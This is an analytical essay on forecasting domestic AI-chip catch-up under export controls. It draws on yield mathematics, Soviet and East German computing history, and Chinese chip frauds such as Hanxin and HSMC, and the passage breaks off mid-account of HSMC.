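# What failed state computing projects reveal about forecasting domestic AI catch-up

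## What does catching up under technology denial mean?

Technology denial is the refusal by leading states to sell a country certain goods, tools or know-how. Governments have used it against rivals' computing industries since the early Cold War, and the states they cut off have often tried to build at home what they could not buy. Many of these programmes spent large sums and produced little usable computing power, though some succeeded. China is the main case today, because the United States has restricted its access to AI chips and the means of making them since 2022. This history may help to estimate whether a denied actor (a state subject to technology denial, or a firm in it) can build frontier AI with its own means. "Frontier" here means the best performance offered anywhere in the world at a given date, so the standard a denied actor must reach changes over time.

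The main Cold War instrument of technology denial was CoCom, the committee through which Western states coordinated export controls on the communist bloc from 1949 to 1994. Its members negotiated over which goods to embargo, focusing on nuclear technology, munitions and high technology. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010), a history thesis on Western controls and Soviet technology policy, ranks computers among the most tightly controlled items. Members could license exceptions, so an embargo did not always stop a buyer from getting a particular machine.

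### From chip design to data centre

To design an AI chip, engineers use specialised software to arrange billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the arithmetic, into circuits. Nvidia, the American market leader, and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, rely on foundries, companies that manufacture chips to other firms' designs. The most advanced foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, and China's leading one is SMIC.

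The foundry prints the circuits onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, by lithography. A machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and chemical steps carve the pattern into the material underneath. The foundry repeats this cycle for dozens of layers. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, while the newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a shorter wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. A foundry without EUV can still print fine features by splitting one layer across several DUV exposures, but the extra passes slow production, raise the cost and create more chances for error.

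Each generation of chip manufacturing is called a process node and has a nominal size, such as 7 nm. A smaller number means denser circuits, but the sizes aren't actual measurements, so transistor density is better for comparing processes. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits roughly 224 million transistors per square millimetre, while SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million.

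No foundry gets a working chip from every spot on the wafer. Dust and small processing errors leave defects, and the share of chips that work is the yield. Suppose that defects fall at random with an average density D. A die, the single piece of silicon cut from the wafer, then carries D × A defects on average if its area is A, and the chance that it carries none is

yield = exp(−D × A)

At a density of 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a die of 400 square millimetres (4 square centimetres) has 0.8 defects on average, so the yield is exp(−0.8), or 45%. A die of 800 square millimetres averages 1.6 defects, and the yield drops to exp(−1.6), or 20%. Ignoring waste at the round edge, a 300 mm wafer has space for about 177 of the smaller dies or 88 of the larger, which leaves 79 good small dies or 18 good large ones. Even if each large die counts as two small ones, the wafer of large dies produces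 less than half as much working silicon.

The penalty grows quickly as the process gets dirtier:

| Defects per cm² | Yield at 400 mm² | Yield at 800 mm² | Good 400 mm² dies per wafer | Good 800 mm² dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 82% | 67% | 145 | 59 |
| 0.2 | 45% | 20% | 79 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 2% | 24 | 2 |

AI chips are among the largest made, and many designs come close to the limit of about 850 square millimetres for a single logic die. A phone processor may cover only 100 square millimetres. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, a die that small still yields 61%, so a foundry can make phone chips profitably on a process that would lose it a lot of money on AI chips. Success with phone chips is therefore weak evidence about AI chips on the same node. The formula somewhat understates the yield of large dies, since real defects tend to cluster and designers can switch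 off a faulty block and sell the rest. Even so, low yields push designers toward smaller dies. Huawei went from two dies of about 665 square millimetres in its 2025 flagship to two of about 400 in the successor, and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason.

Processing power is of little use if data arrives too slowly. Leading AI chips therefore depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the logic die. Packaging joins the logic dies and HBM stacks by mounting them on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon with thousands of fine wires that connect them. Nvidia's Blackwell chip combines two logic dies and eight HBM stacks this way. Packaging yield, the share of packages that work, falls with each part added because any part can fail to attach correctly. If each of Blackwell's ten parts attaches correctly 99%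 of the time, about 90% of packages work; at 95%, only about 60% do. Each failed package wastes good dies and scarce memory.

The finished chip needs software that translates a model's calculations into instructions and keeps the arithmetic units busy. Nvidia's CUDA is far more mature than Huawei's equivalent, CANN, so a Huawei chip probably delivers a smaller share of its rated speed in use than an Nvidia chip does. The chips also need data centres, with buildings, electricity and fast networks. The networks matter because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips working together, and they lose time whenever they wait for data from one another.

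### What the US controls cover

American controls now affect most of this chain. They began in earnest on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them, goods for supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. McGuire, who argues for keeping the controls in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, puts the original cut-off for finished chips at the level of Nvidia's A100, a product from 2020. The bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives the thresholds for factories. Suppliers need a licence to equip a plant in China that makes logic chips with the three-dimensional transistors typical of 16 or 14 nm and below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nm or less, or flash storage with 128 layers or more. If the plant is Chinese-owned,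 officials refuse the licence by default. The controls also limit how Americans may help such plants, and they cover some goods that foreign companies make with US technology.

The United States restricted more chipmaking tools and tightened its chip limits in October 2023, then extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) covers any HBM with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, a threshold that every HBM stack then in production exceeded. The stated purpose was to slow China's efforts to make its own advanced AI chips, which still relied on imported HBM. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2024) counted new or revised controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software tools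 in the same package.

During 2026 the US loosened some export controls and tightened others. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips up to the class of Nvidia's H200. One condition caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of those to US customers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports licences for more than 879,000 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records list the chips as approved, not shipped.

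The tightening concerns rented computing power. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million points of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. That equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small fraction of a frontier training cluster.

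The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would go further by targeting immersion DUV machines, the advanced type of DUV equipment, and support for those already in China, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise". People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet, carried the remark on 4 December in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Any forecast about Chinese chips therefore depends on assumptions about which controls will apply and how many allies will enforce them.

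### Total compute, and two ways to state a gap

A country's capacity for AI depends on all its chips together. For any producer in any year,

total compute = number of chips × performance per chip

Shortfalls in the number of chips and in performance per chip multiply. A producer that makes a quarter as many chips as the leader, each with a seventh of the performance, produces one twenty-eighth of the leader's compute. To add up different kinds of chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, so two chips that each run at half the speed of an H100 count as one. The conversion uses rated speed, so it leaves out differences in memory, networking and software. A country can also use chips that aren't counted in its production for the year, including earlier purchases, legal imports and smuggled chips.

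A gap can be measured as a lag in years or as a ratio between leader and follower, and the ratio can grow while the lag stays the same. The lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. If the frontier improves by a factor of g each year, a lag of L years corresponds to a ratio of g to the power L. A follower four years behind is therefore 16 times behind if the frontier doubles each year, and about five times behind if it grows by half each year. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, but it expects the on-paper gap per chip to widen from about 7 times in 2026 to 17.5 times in 2027.

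A lag also depends on what counts as matching the leader. Epoch AI calls Huawei's chips four years behind in 2026 because the best of them delivers about half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which first shipped in 2022. Strictly, a chip with half the H100's performance is more than four years behind. The lag is still more useful for estimating when a denied actor will be able to repeat something the leader has already done, but the ratio is better for comparing the two at a single date, such as when asking who can train the larger model next year.

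### Three grades of catch-up

"Catching up" can mean at least three things. A demonstration is one working example, volume production is large output at usable cost, and parity is output and quality equal to the frontier. A country can achieve a demonstration and still be far from volume production. In the yield table, a foundry with 0.5 defects per square centimetre gets about two good large dies from a wafer, which is enough for a demonstration but far too few for a viable business.

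The forecast "China will have its own advanced AI chips by 2028" cannot be scored because it does not specify the grade. If SMIC makes a few thousand good chips in 2027 at enormous cost, an optimist can reasonably call the forecast correct and a sceptic can reasonably call it wrong. The forecast also needs a number, since "large output" could mean a hundred thousand H100-equivalents a year or ten million. It should also specify whether the standard is fixed, such as matching the H100, or moving, such as matching whatever Nvidia sells in 2028.

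Engineers who took apart Huawei's leading chip of 2025 found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korean firms. Such a chip adds to the compute China can use but is poor evidence of what China can make. A forecast about domestic catch-up should therefore say which inputs must be domestic, down to the memory and perhaps the lithography machines.

Explanations of why denied states fall short of the grade of catch-up they aimed for often cite three suspected causes. Corruption means officials or managers divert money or fake results for private gain, so spending rises without producing working capacity. Misallocation means money, people or machines go to projects that cannot use them well, even if everyone involved is honest. Weak absorptive capacity means a state or firm lacks the ability to recognise, master and apply outside knowledge, so even good equipment or complete blueprints give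 poor results. A project can also fail with none of these faults, because the denied input had no substitute or because the frontier moved faster than a competent follower could.

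## Why did the Soviet bloc fall behind in computing?

The Soviet Union and East Germany both tried to build a computing industry while foreign governments restricted their access to technology. They had capable engineers and firm political backing, and each produced a few machines or chips that foreign experts admired, but neither reached volume production at a cost ordinary users could afford. The two countries started from very different positions. *Constructing Socialism* (Stokes 2000) points out that communist rule in East Germany began in an advanced industrial economy. So inherited backwardness, a common explanation for Soviet failures, doesn't explain the East German ones.

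### Zelenograd

In 1958, American engineers made the first integrated circuits, which put several electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. On 8 August 1962, the Soviet leadership signed a decree to create a national centre for microelectronics near Moscow, in a new town soon named Zelenograd. Malashevich and Malashevich's *The Zelenograd Center of Microelectronics* traces the plan to Alexander Shokin, who ran the state committee for electronics. Shokin won over Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, partly by arranging for him to see a tiny radio and a compact control computer in Leningrad that May. The decree called for five research institutes and three experimental plants to develop circuits, along with the materials and machines for making them, and then pass the finished designs to factories elsewhere. Zelenograd had 12,800 workers by early 1971. In 1976, the government built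 a network of 39 enterprises around it, with almost 80,000 workers.

The centre needed this breadth because CoCom kept Soviet chipmakers from ordering most materials, instruments and machines abroad. Soviet agents obtained some foreign samples, but only in tiny quantities, and engineers couldn't copy them exactly because Soviet materials and equipment were different. Sometimes they made a chip with the same function, and sometimes they designed their own. According to a popular story, Shokin ordered an exact copy of the SN-51, an early Texas Instruments circuit. Malashevich and Malashevich don't mention such an order, but the problems they describe would have made it hard to carry out.

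By one estimate, Zelenograd lagged the best foreign designs by zero to three years between 1964 and 1980. The main example is memory chips. Intel released a 4-kilobit chip in 1974, and Angstrem, a Zelenograd plant, followed in 1975. Angstrem's 16-kilobit chip came out in early 1978, a year or less after Intel's, and both firms had a 64-kilobit chip in 1979.

One of the two authors works at Angstrem, and other evidence suggests that these dates mark first samples, not regular supply. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), a declassified assessment, concluded that the Soviets probably had a 64-kilobit chip in sample production by the early 1980s. *Die „Schürer-Mittag-Kontroverse“ im SED-Politbüro, Mai 1988* (Mittag and Honecker, 1988), a set of papers from the East German leadership, shows that the Soviets first delivered such chips to East Germany in 1987. Exports to this close ally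 therefore began eight years after the claimed demonstration.

Malashevich and Malashevich trace the start of the decline to production volume. The state couldn't afford enough capacity in the ordinary factories, so it made the experimental plants fill the orders. Engineers then had little opportunity to try new materials and processes, and by about 1980 the lag was growing.

### From the BESM-6 to copies of IBM

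Computer designers ran into the same weakness earlier. In 1968 Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow switched on the first BESM-6, a supercomputer that used only Soviet technology. According to the online history *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2*, it was ten times as fast as any earlier Soviet machine. The world's fastest computers, made by the American firm Control Data, were only a little over twice as fast as the BESM-6.

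The best Soviet computer was about a factor of two behind the frontier, but Soviet factories built only about 350 of that model over 20 years. A census in January 1970 counted 5,500 working computers in the Soviet Union, 24,000 in Western Europe and 62,500 in the United States, about 11 times the Soviet total.

According to Cappiello, the Soviet leadership turned to foreign technology in 1967, when a resolution made imported computers part of a plan to raise Soviet output. Foreign machines were already better, and buying or copying them looked quicker and cheaper than domestic research. Soviet institutes dropped much of their original work and began reverse engineering foreign machines, taking them apart to learn how to reproduce them.

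The Soviet bloc mainly tried to copy IBM's System/360, a family of computers introduced in 1964. Programs written for one model could run on others, so a large stock of software had built up, and a faithful copy could run it too. The Soviet Union and six allies divided the work. Soviet engineers designed the machines and made the central processors, Czechoslovakia supplied many of the integrated circuits, and Hungary supplied magnetic memories. They called their computers Ryad, Russian for "row" or "series", and showed the first six models in Moscow in May 1973.

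The planners wanted 35,000 Ryad computers in operation by 1980. In the first five years the bloc made about 5,000, while IBM sold about 35,000 System/360s. *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2* reports that annual output never exceeded a third of the plan. Still, the programme added nearly as many computers as the Soviet Union had owned in 1970, and these ran proven software.

Copying seems to have held the lag in years roughly constant. The CIA found that Soviet models in the first Ryad generation entered use seven to eight years after their IBM counterparts. The second generation, which copied IBM's System/370, had the same delay. A copier has to wait until the original is available and then needs time to understand it, which the CIA estimated at one to four years for a microprocessor. If the leader's performance per dollar rises by 25% a year, a lag of seven and a half years leaves the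 follower behind by a factor of five. The CIA thought the Ryads were about four years further behind when quantity, quality and cost were included, which would raise the factor to 13.

Some insiders later regretted the decision to copy Western computers. Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister of the radio industry, said that of two possible paths "we chose the wrong one". Cappiello argues that copying crippled a strong branch of Soviet research and left it dependent on Western innovation.

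However, the shortage of computers was severe before the first Ryad existed, and Soviet designs that didn't copy IBM fell behind too. Lebedev's old institute later developed the Elbrus-1, which borrowed some of its structure from an American Burroughs machine but could in principle link up to ten processors. One CIA informant knew of only a single Elbrus that had more than one. In 1985 the Soviets still had nothing comparable to the Cray-1, an American supercomputer first delivered in 1976. The CIA estimated that they built five to ten Elbrus machines a year, about as many machines as Cray delivered, so the gap among the most powerful machines was in performance, not numbers. Copying set a minimum lag for mainframes, but original designs probably wouldn't have done much better with the same factories.

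### What the CIA measured in 1985

The CIA measured the lag separately for each type of technology. The supercomputer figure below is based on the Cray-1's delivery date and the CIA's view that no Soviet equivalent would appear before 1985.

| Technology | US lead |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor working memory | 3–5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 years |
| Large multi-user and real-time software | 5–10 years |
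| Mainframes | 7–8 years |
| Supercomputers | at least 9 years |
| High-performance magnetic disks | about 10 years |
| Magnetic tape drives | 18 years |

The widest gaps were in disks and tape drives, which store data on moving magnetic surfaces and need precise mechanical parts. These gaps limited the whole computer. Western engineers believed poor disks would severely hamper any Soviet machine running above about 5 million operations per second. Larger versions of the Elbrus-1 already had nominal speeds above that.

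The analysts compared the dates when American and Soviet producers first delivered civilian products with the same function. Their figures are therefore closer to the Soviet lag in demonstrating a product than to the lag in producing it in volume. They said the lag would be several years longer on average if it accounted for the quantity and quality of output.

The Soviet Union produced far fewer microprocessors and minicomputers than the West. Companies in the non-communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, according to an American market research firm. The CIA suspected from fragmentary information that Soviet output was two to three orders of magnitude lower, which implies 60,000 to 600,000. In 1979 Soviet officials, who were having trouble with yield and reliability, hoped to make 1,000 minicomputers of their main series a year by 1982. The American firm DEC,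 whose PDP-11 the Soviets had copied for several models, had almost 100,000 PDP-11s installed by the end of 1981, after about a decade of production.

Soviet chips were also expensive. Yury Nesterikhin, the director of a Soviet automation institute, said that microprocessors cost ten times as much in the Soviet Union as elsewhere (Wellman 1989, *A Chip in the Curtain*). An American surgeon who had visited Moscow reported in 1984 that the quoted price of the Agat, a Soviet personal computer based on the Apple, was $17,000, about ten times the price of an Apple. A later estimate put its value at $5,000, still several times that of comparable Western machines. The Soviets eventually gave up mass-producing the Agat because of its cost and poor quality.

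The Soviet armed forces suffered less from these shortages. The CIA judged that the country had enough computers for high-priority projects that needed only a few. Designers could also work around unreliable parts when cost mattered little, for example by putting three computers on each intercontinental missile so that it would still work if one failed. Ordinary Soviet factories and offices did not have this priority, nor did the Soviet Union's allies.

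### How low volume keeps yield low

Low output was both a result and a cause of Soviet weakness in chipmaking. Engineers find the processing step that ruins chips by comparing large numbers of good and bad ones. According to the CIA, American manufacturers credited much of their high yield to enormous production runs, which quickly exposed the steps that caused most rejects.

Suppose that 20% of a factory's chips work, and an engineer believes that changing one step would raise the share to 22%. To have an 80% chance of telling such an improvement from luck, the engineer needs to test about 6,500 chips made each way, or 13,000 in total, which takes about 160 wafers at 80 chips per wafer. A factory that processes 1,000 wafers a week can make that many in about a day, but one that processes 20 a week needs two months, and by then a new batch of chemicals or a worn machine part may also have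 changed the yield. The small factory therefore makes fewer improvements each year, so its chips remain expensive and it has trouble finding enough buyers to justify a larger run.

If the cost of a chip falls by a fifth every time a producer's total output doubles, then by a rough calculation, a producer with a hundredth of the leader's output would be between six and seven doublings behind, and its chips would cost about four times as much. A producer with a thousandth of the output would be ten doublings behind, and its chips would cost about nine times as much. Nesterikhin's tenfold price gap is close to the upper figure. Planners set Soviet prices, so the match doesn't prove that low volume caused the gap, but low volume alone could explain a large part of it.

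Soviet producers also divided their small output among many products. Zelenograd alone had designed 1,020 types of integrated circuit by 1975. The CIA identified 20 types of Soviet microprocessor, and its volume estimates imply that average production was only 3,000 to 30,000 a year per type. The CIA thought this variety sensible because it let designers choose between speed, power use and resistance to radiation, but it also gave factories less practice making each type.

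Many of these microprocessors were "bit-slice" devices, which split the work of one processor among several simpler chips. The CIA saw them as a sign of weak manufacturing. Contamination during manufacturing ruins a smaller share of small, simple chips than of large ones, as the yield formula predicts, but a processor made from several chips is bulkier, more expensive and less reliable than a single chip.

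### The CIA's list of causes

The CIA attributed the lag mainly to how the Soviet system organised work. Central planners fixed supplies in advance, but computer production often required changes to designs or manufacturing methods, and the unplanned parts these changes called for ran short. Plant managers had to meet output quotas, often by sacrificing quality, and had little to gain from trying a new process that might fail.

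Design institutes and factories belonged to separate organisations that coordinated poorly. Some designs reached factories that couldn't make them, and engineers had to redesign them. Secrecy made coordination worse, and institutes sometimes duplicated each other's work without knowing it. Ministries also competed. In the early 1980s the electronics ministry decided to make its own minicomputers, although the instruments ministry already made most minicomputers and depended on the electronics ministry for chips.

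Users suffered from poor installation and late repairs, and had few ways to tell designers what was wrong. Some officials also restricted access to computers because they feared people might use them against the state. Finally, because the bloc was already behind, Soviet engineers had too few computers for designing chips and controlling factories, which slowed work that might have helped it catch up.

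Intelligence analysts made these judgements without ranking the causes or testing them against a comparable country. East Germany provides a partial test. It also had central planning and quotas, but its industrial tradition was older, and historians have been able to read the state's own files.

### East Germany bets on the megabit chip

The East German leadership made microelectronics a priority in June 1977, according to the federal archive's Stasi-Mediathek. Marotz (2014), in *On the way to world class*, reports that the ruling party's Central Committee learned that year of a gap of up to nine years. Its main concern was exports, because East Germany sold machine tools and other equipment abroad and customers increasingly expected electronic controls.

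Spending rose quickly. Stokes puts the cost of microelectronics research and development at about 20 billion East German marks between 1981 and 1988. The ministry for electronics and its factories employed about a third of the country's research and development staff. In 1986 the leadership approved a programme for "highest integration", whose best-known goal was a memory chip holding 1 megabit, or about a million bits. The optics manufacturer Carl Zeiss led the work on the chip, while a group of chip factories based in Erfurt prepared for mass production. The programme had 2.2 billion marks for research and 6.4 billion for plant for 1987 to 1990.

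The plant budget averages 1.6 billion marks a year. Mittag and Honecker give energy investment in 1988 as 12.1 billion marks, or 28.1% of all industrial investment, so the total was about 43 billion. On that basis, the programme took just under 4% of industrial investment. If all of its plant was new capacity, it took about 8% of net investment, which excludes the replacement of worn equipment. This is a large commitment to one product family, but these percentages understate how short the country was of engineers and Western currency.

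The programme soon had trouble turning prototypes into products. Engineers completed a prototype 256-kilobit chip on 7 October 1987, the country's national day, a year ahead of plan. Yet according to an internal progress report that Stokes found in the archives, the older 64-kilobit chip had still not reached stable series production with acceptable yields by the end of that year. The Politburo received a more favourable account, which stated only that series production of the 64-kilobit chip began in 1987. For the megabit chip, the project lacked about half the equipment it needed for pilot production and, by its leader's estimate, 30% of the staff.

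In spring 1988, Gerhard Schürer, the head of East Germany's State Planning Commission, proposed that the state build no more chip plants for the time being and give more money to makers of industrial machinery, which earned good returns abroad. Günter Mittag, the party's economics secretary, called this "incomprehensible and wrong". Mittag argued that imports were not a safe alternative. East Germany had spent 481 million hard-currency marks on Western components in six years, and in 1987 the Soviet Union had delivered only 60% of the components it had promised.

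Mittag also pointed to profits within the bloc. For every 100 marks' worth of computers at domestic prices, the manufacturer Robotron earned 442 marks in sales to socialist countries. For integrated circuits, the figure was 202 marks. Sales of electronics to Western and other market economies brought in only 95 marks per 100 on average. Buyers in the bloc couldn't easily get anything better, so profits from them were a poor guide to whether East German chips could compete. Mittag had a real supply problem, but these figures made his solution look better than it was.

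The bloc couldn't supply everything the new factories needed. Mittag's papers list 84 types of equipment for making the megabit chip. East Germany agreed to develop 29 of them, the Soviet Union 33, and other allies 7, which left 15 without a named supplier in the bloc.

Agents and front companies tried to obtain the missing technology. In 1979 East Germany's electronics ministry received 48 million hard-currency marks for special imports from the West, with another 60 million set aside for embargoed equipment the next year. Japanese firms, above all Toshiba, sold knowledge as well as machines. Stokes describes a 1981 visit to Toshiba's president by the head of the Erfurt group, who asked for an exposure machine and for help with the yields of 16-kilobit chips. The president agreed to most of the requests after the visitor came close to threatening to stop doing business with Toshiba. A year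 later, under American pressure, Toshiba told an East German informant that cooperation could not continue as before.

Park, writing in the German weekly *Jungle World* in 2019, says the megabit chip depended on equipment and parts from Western suppliers, which reached East Germany through countries such as India and Vietnam. The route was unreliable. In January 1989 the Stasi, the East German secret police, reported that series production was at risk because of an undelivered high-voltage implanter, a machine that shoots charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. East German agents had bought one in the United States and moved it as far as Argentina, but the aircraft meant to carry it onward had no permission to take off.

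By then the regime had already celebrated the chip, named U61000. A delegation presented it to Erich Honecker, the country's leader, on 12 September 1988. It is uncertain what Honecker received. The Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's *Speicherbaustein U61000C* states that employees swapped the original for a similar part shortly before the ceremony and that one of them still has it. Stokes thinks the chip Honecker later took to Moscow may have come from the West and, if not, was a laborious copy of Western technology. Park dismisses as a rumour the claim that the U61000 copied a Japanese design, though the Stasi had obtained Toshiba's design papers.

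The Dresden research centre made its megabit chip only in small quantities. Marotz notes that Toshiba had been mass-producing one for two years and was already developing a 4-megabit version. East Germany's 4-megabit project had only 20 of its 100 planned researchers at the start of 1988.

Schürer, Beil and colleagues (1989) presented *Analyse der ökonomischen Lage der DDR mit Schlußfolgerungen*, an assessment of the East German economy, to the Politburo on 30 October 1989, ten days before the Berlin Wall opened. A passage apparently from this document, printed in the journal *Zwie-Gespräch* (1995), puts the cost of East German microelectronics at several times the international level. Using and exporting the products required a subsidy of more than 3 billion marks a year, almost twice the annual plant budget of the 1986 programme.

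Reunification in 1990 ended the effort to build a separate industry, but chipmaking in the region survived. Park traces "Silicon Saxony", the chip cluster that later developed there, to the Dresden centre. The skills in Dresden evidently had value once the people who had them could buy equipment freely and sell to a world market.

### How the cost gap grew

Widely quoted figures compare the cost of East German memory chips with Western prices:

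| Chip | East German cost, marks | Western price, marks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-kilobit | 40 | 4.50 | about 9 |
| 256-kilobit | 534 | 5–7 | about 76–107 |
| 1-megabit | not given | not given | about 100 |

The evidence for these figures is uneven. The ratio for the megabit chip comes from Marotz, while Stokes gives no unit costs for the two smaller chips. But he cites a report from the late 1970s that put the costs of East German microelectronics at five to ten times the international level, which fits the ratio for the 64-kilobit chip. In these figures, the ratio rises roughly tenfold with the 256-kilobit chip. It shows no clear further rise with the megabit chip, because that chip's ratio of about 100 falls inside the range for the 256-kilobit chip.

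East German and Western marks had different values, so the ratios don't measure efficiency exactly. But a different exchange rate would change them all by the same proportion, so it couldn't produce the rise by itself. Timing matters more, because the two newest East German chips came from early, small-scale production, which is expensive for every producer, and Western manufacturers were already past that stage. Part of the increase therefore reflects how new each product was.

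The yield formula gives another reason to expect the gap to grow. If a follower's process leaves ΔD more defects per square centimetre than the leader's, the leader's yield is higher by a factor of

exp(ΔD × A)

where A is the chip's area. With four extra defects per square centimetre, the factor is 2.7 for a chip of 25 square millimetres, 7.4 for one of 50 and 55 for one of 100. Doubling the area squares the factor. Memory chips tended to grow with each generation even as their circuits became finer, and finer circuits are vulnerable to smaller specks of dust. A follower whose factories stay equally clean therefore falls further behind in cost with each new generation.

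### Which causes the two cases share

The clearest shared cause is that bloc countries made too many different products, each in low volume. According to the passage in Zwie-Gespräch, poor division of labour within the bloc forced East Germany to develop and make a wide range of microelectronic products. The CIA's count of Soviet microprocessors also supports this explanation. A larger protected market might have helped if the allies had specialised and delivered what they promised, but shortfalls in Soviet deliveries pushed East Germany toward making more types of product itself.

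Weak suppliers held back both countries as well. A Japanese company built a new memory plant in Yerevan, but it produced far below capacity because Soviet metals were poor. East German engineers waited for Soviet equipment that arrived late, worked unreliably or never came. Western export controls made these shortages harder to overcome, though neither case shows by how much.

Both countries also copied machines that were old by the time the copies were ready. In late 1985 an East German ministry ordered Robotron to reproduce a DEC computer from the late 1970s. Robotron's engineers objected that the design would be ten years old when production began, and asked to copy something newer. The ministry refused because East Germany could make most of the older design's parts itself and could find parts elsewhere in an emergency.

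Too few computers in the Soviet bloc reached the people who designed and made things. Stokes reports that East Germany had eight systems for computer-aided design and manufacturing per 1,000 employees in 1987, compared with 111 in West Germany in 1985. The CIA had described the same problem in the Soviet Union, where the shortage of computers slowed the design of better ones.

Soviet bloc designers were better able to absorb and apply outside knowledge than these results suggest. Lebedev's team came close to the frontier with the BESM-6, and the East Germans could reproduce complex Western machines. The bloc struggled to get suppliers, factories and users to work together, and a state can't fix that by training a few more excellent designers.

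Misallocation is easier to see in East Germany. Stokes argues that a small country would have done better to make simpler electronics and use them throughout its industry, leaving the most advanced chips to richer states. Mittag's side could reply that export customers wanted modern electronics and that foreign supply was insecure. But the megabit chip did little to solve either problem, because East Germany couldn't make it cheaply or in quantity. Developing it also took engineers and money from the machinery makers Schürer wanted to support.

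Corruption appears to have played a small part in both failures, although the Soviet evidence is thin. The CIA didn't list it as a cause, but its analysts had little access to factory accounts and could easily have missed theft. *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2* describes widespread corruption under Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union from 1964 to 1982, but doesn't connect it to any particular computer project. Wellman suggests an indirect effect with an invented example in which a factory manager diverts raw materials into a side business and resists a new computer system because it would reveal the missing stock. That could explain some reluctance to use computers, but not low chip yields.

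The East German evidence is stronger because historians have the records of the party, the ministries and the secret police. Stokes blames poor policy, limited resources and weak links between suppliers and customers. There was also deception. For example, at the public presentation of Robotron's copied computer, officials forbade a television crew to film the DEC originals. The deception was mainly meant to protect the regime's prestige and hide breaches of the embargo, and it did not obviously enrich anyone. It still made judgement harder, because leaders who celebrate a single chip have less reason to ask how many the factory can make.

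## How did fraud and misallocation sink Chinese chip projects?

Historians have found little theft behind the Soviet bloc's computing failures. China is a better place to test whether corruption causes such failures, because its courts have convicted several chip executives and reporters have reconstructed one large fraud in detail. China's experience also shows that a chip programme can survive a lot of waste, since the same system funded both the failures and the country's most successful chipmakers.

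### The Hanxin processor

The Hanxin-1, a processor for handling sound and images, was an early fraud. In February 2003 Chen Jin, a dean at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who had once worked for Motorola, presented it as a Chinese design. Experts endorsed it, and state bodies gave Chen's projects more than 100 million yuan. In January 2006 an anonymous insider wrote on a university message board that Chen had bought Motorola chips and had their markings replaced with the Hanxin name. Official investigators found that Chen had faked the results. The university dismissed him that May and the government ended the funding, but no public criminal case followed.

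The reviewers had seen a working chip but hadn't established who made it. This kind of fraud is easiest at the demonstration stage, because one person can relabel a few samples but can't easily fake a supply of millions.

### How HSMC rose and collapsed

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC) was a much larger scheme. Boyd's *Billion Dollar Heist* translates an investigation by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, which drew on insiders and financial records. The man who proposed HSMC used the alias Cao Shan. He had only primary schooling and carried business cards that falsely identified him as vice-president of TSMC. He failed to persuade officials in Guangzhou, Hefei, Chengdu and Nanjing. Then a partner, Long Wei, connected him with the government of Dongxihu, a district of Wuhan.

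Cao's Beijing company and the district set up HSMC in November 2017. The company promised 1.8 billion yuan for a 90% stake, and the district put in 200 million for the other 10%. According to the South China Morning Post's *China's semiconductors*, the Beijing company had still not met its commitment in 2021.

HSMC's backers promised 30,000 wafers a month at 14 nm, with 7 nm to follow. At the time, SMIC had not yet brought a 14 nm chip to market. The local authorities expected HSMC to create 50,000 jobs and 60 billion yuan of output a year. When an employee asked Cao why HSMC didn't start with something easier, he replied that a 65 nm plan would make the company worth 8 billion yuan, while a 14 nm plan would make it worth 120 billion.

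By January 2019 HSMC had received 6.5 billion yuan, and by March it was taking in about 1.5 billion a month. 36Kr traced all of this money to the district. HSMC's general contractor, Torch, also transferred 435 million yuan to it in May 2019 after guaranteeing a loan. Some of the money went to insiders. A consulting firm run by the brother of HSMC director Li Xueyan had engineers write slides about their former employers' technology, and HSMC recorded the cost as technology licensing.

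To look credible, HSMC needed a technical team. Cao offered a dealer in used equipment a commission of 1 million yuan to recruit Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research and development at TSMC. Chiang became chief executive in mid-2019. Engineers followed, some for double their old pay, and the staff grew to more than 400. Chiang's reputation also helped HSMC buy a DUV lithography machine from ASML, whose inspectors called the team the best they had seen in mainland China.

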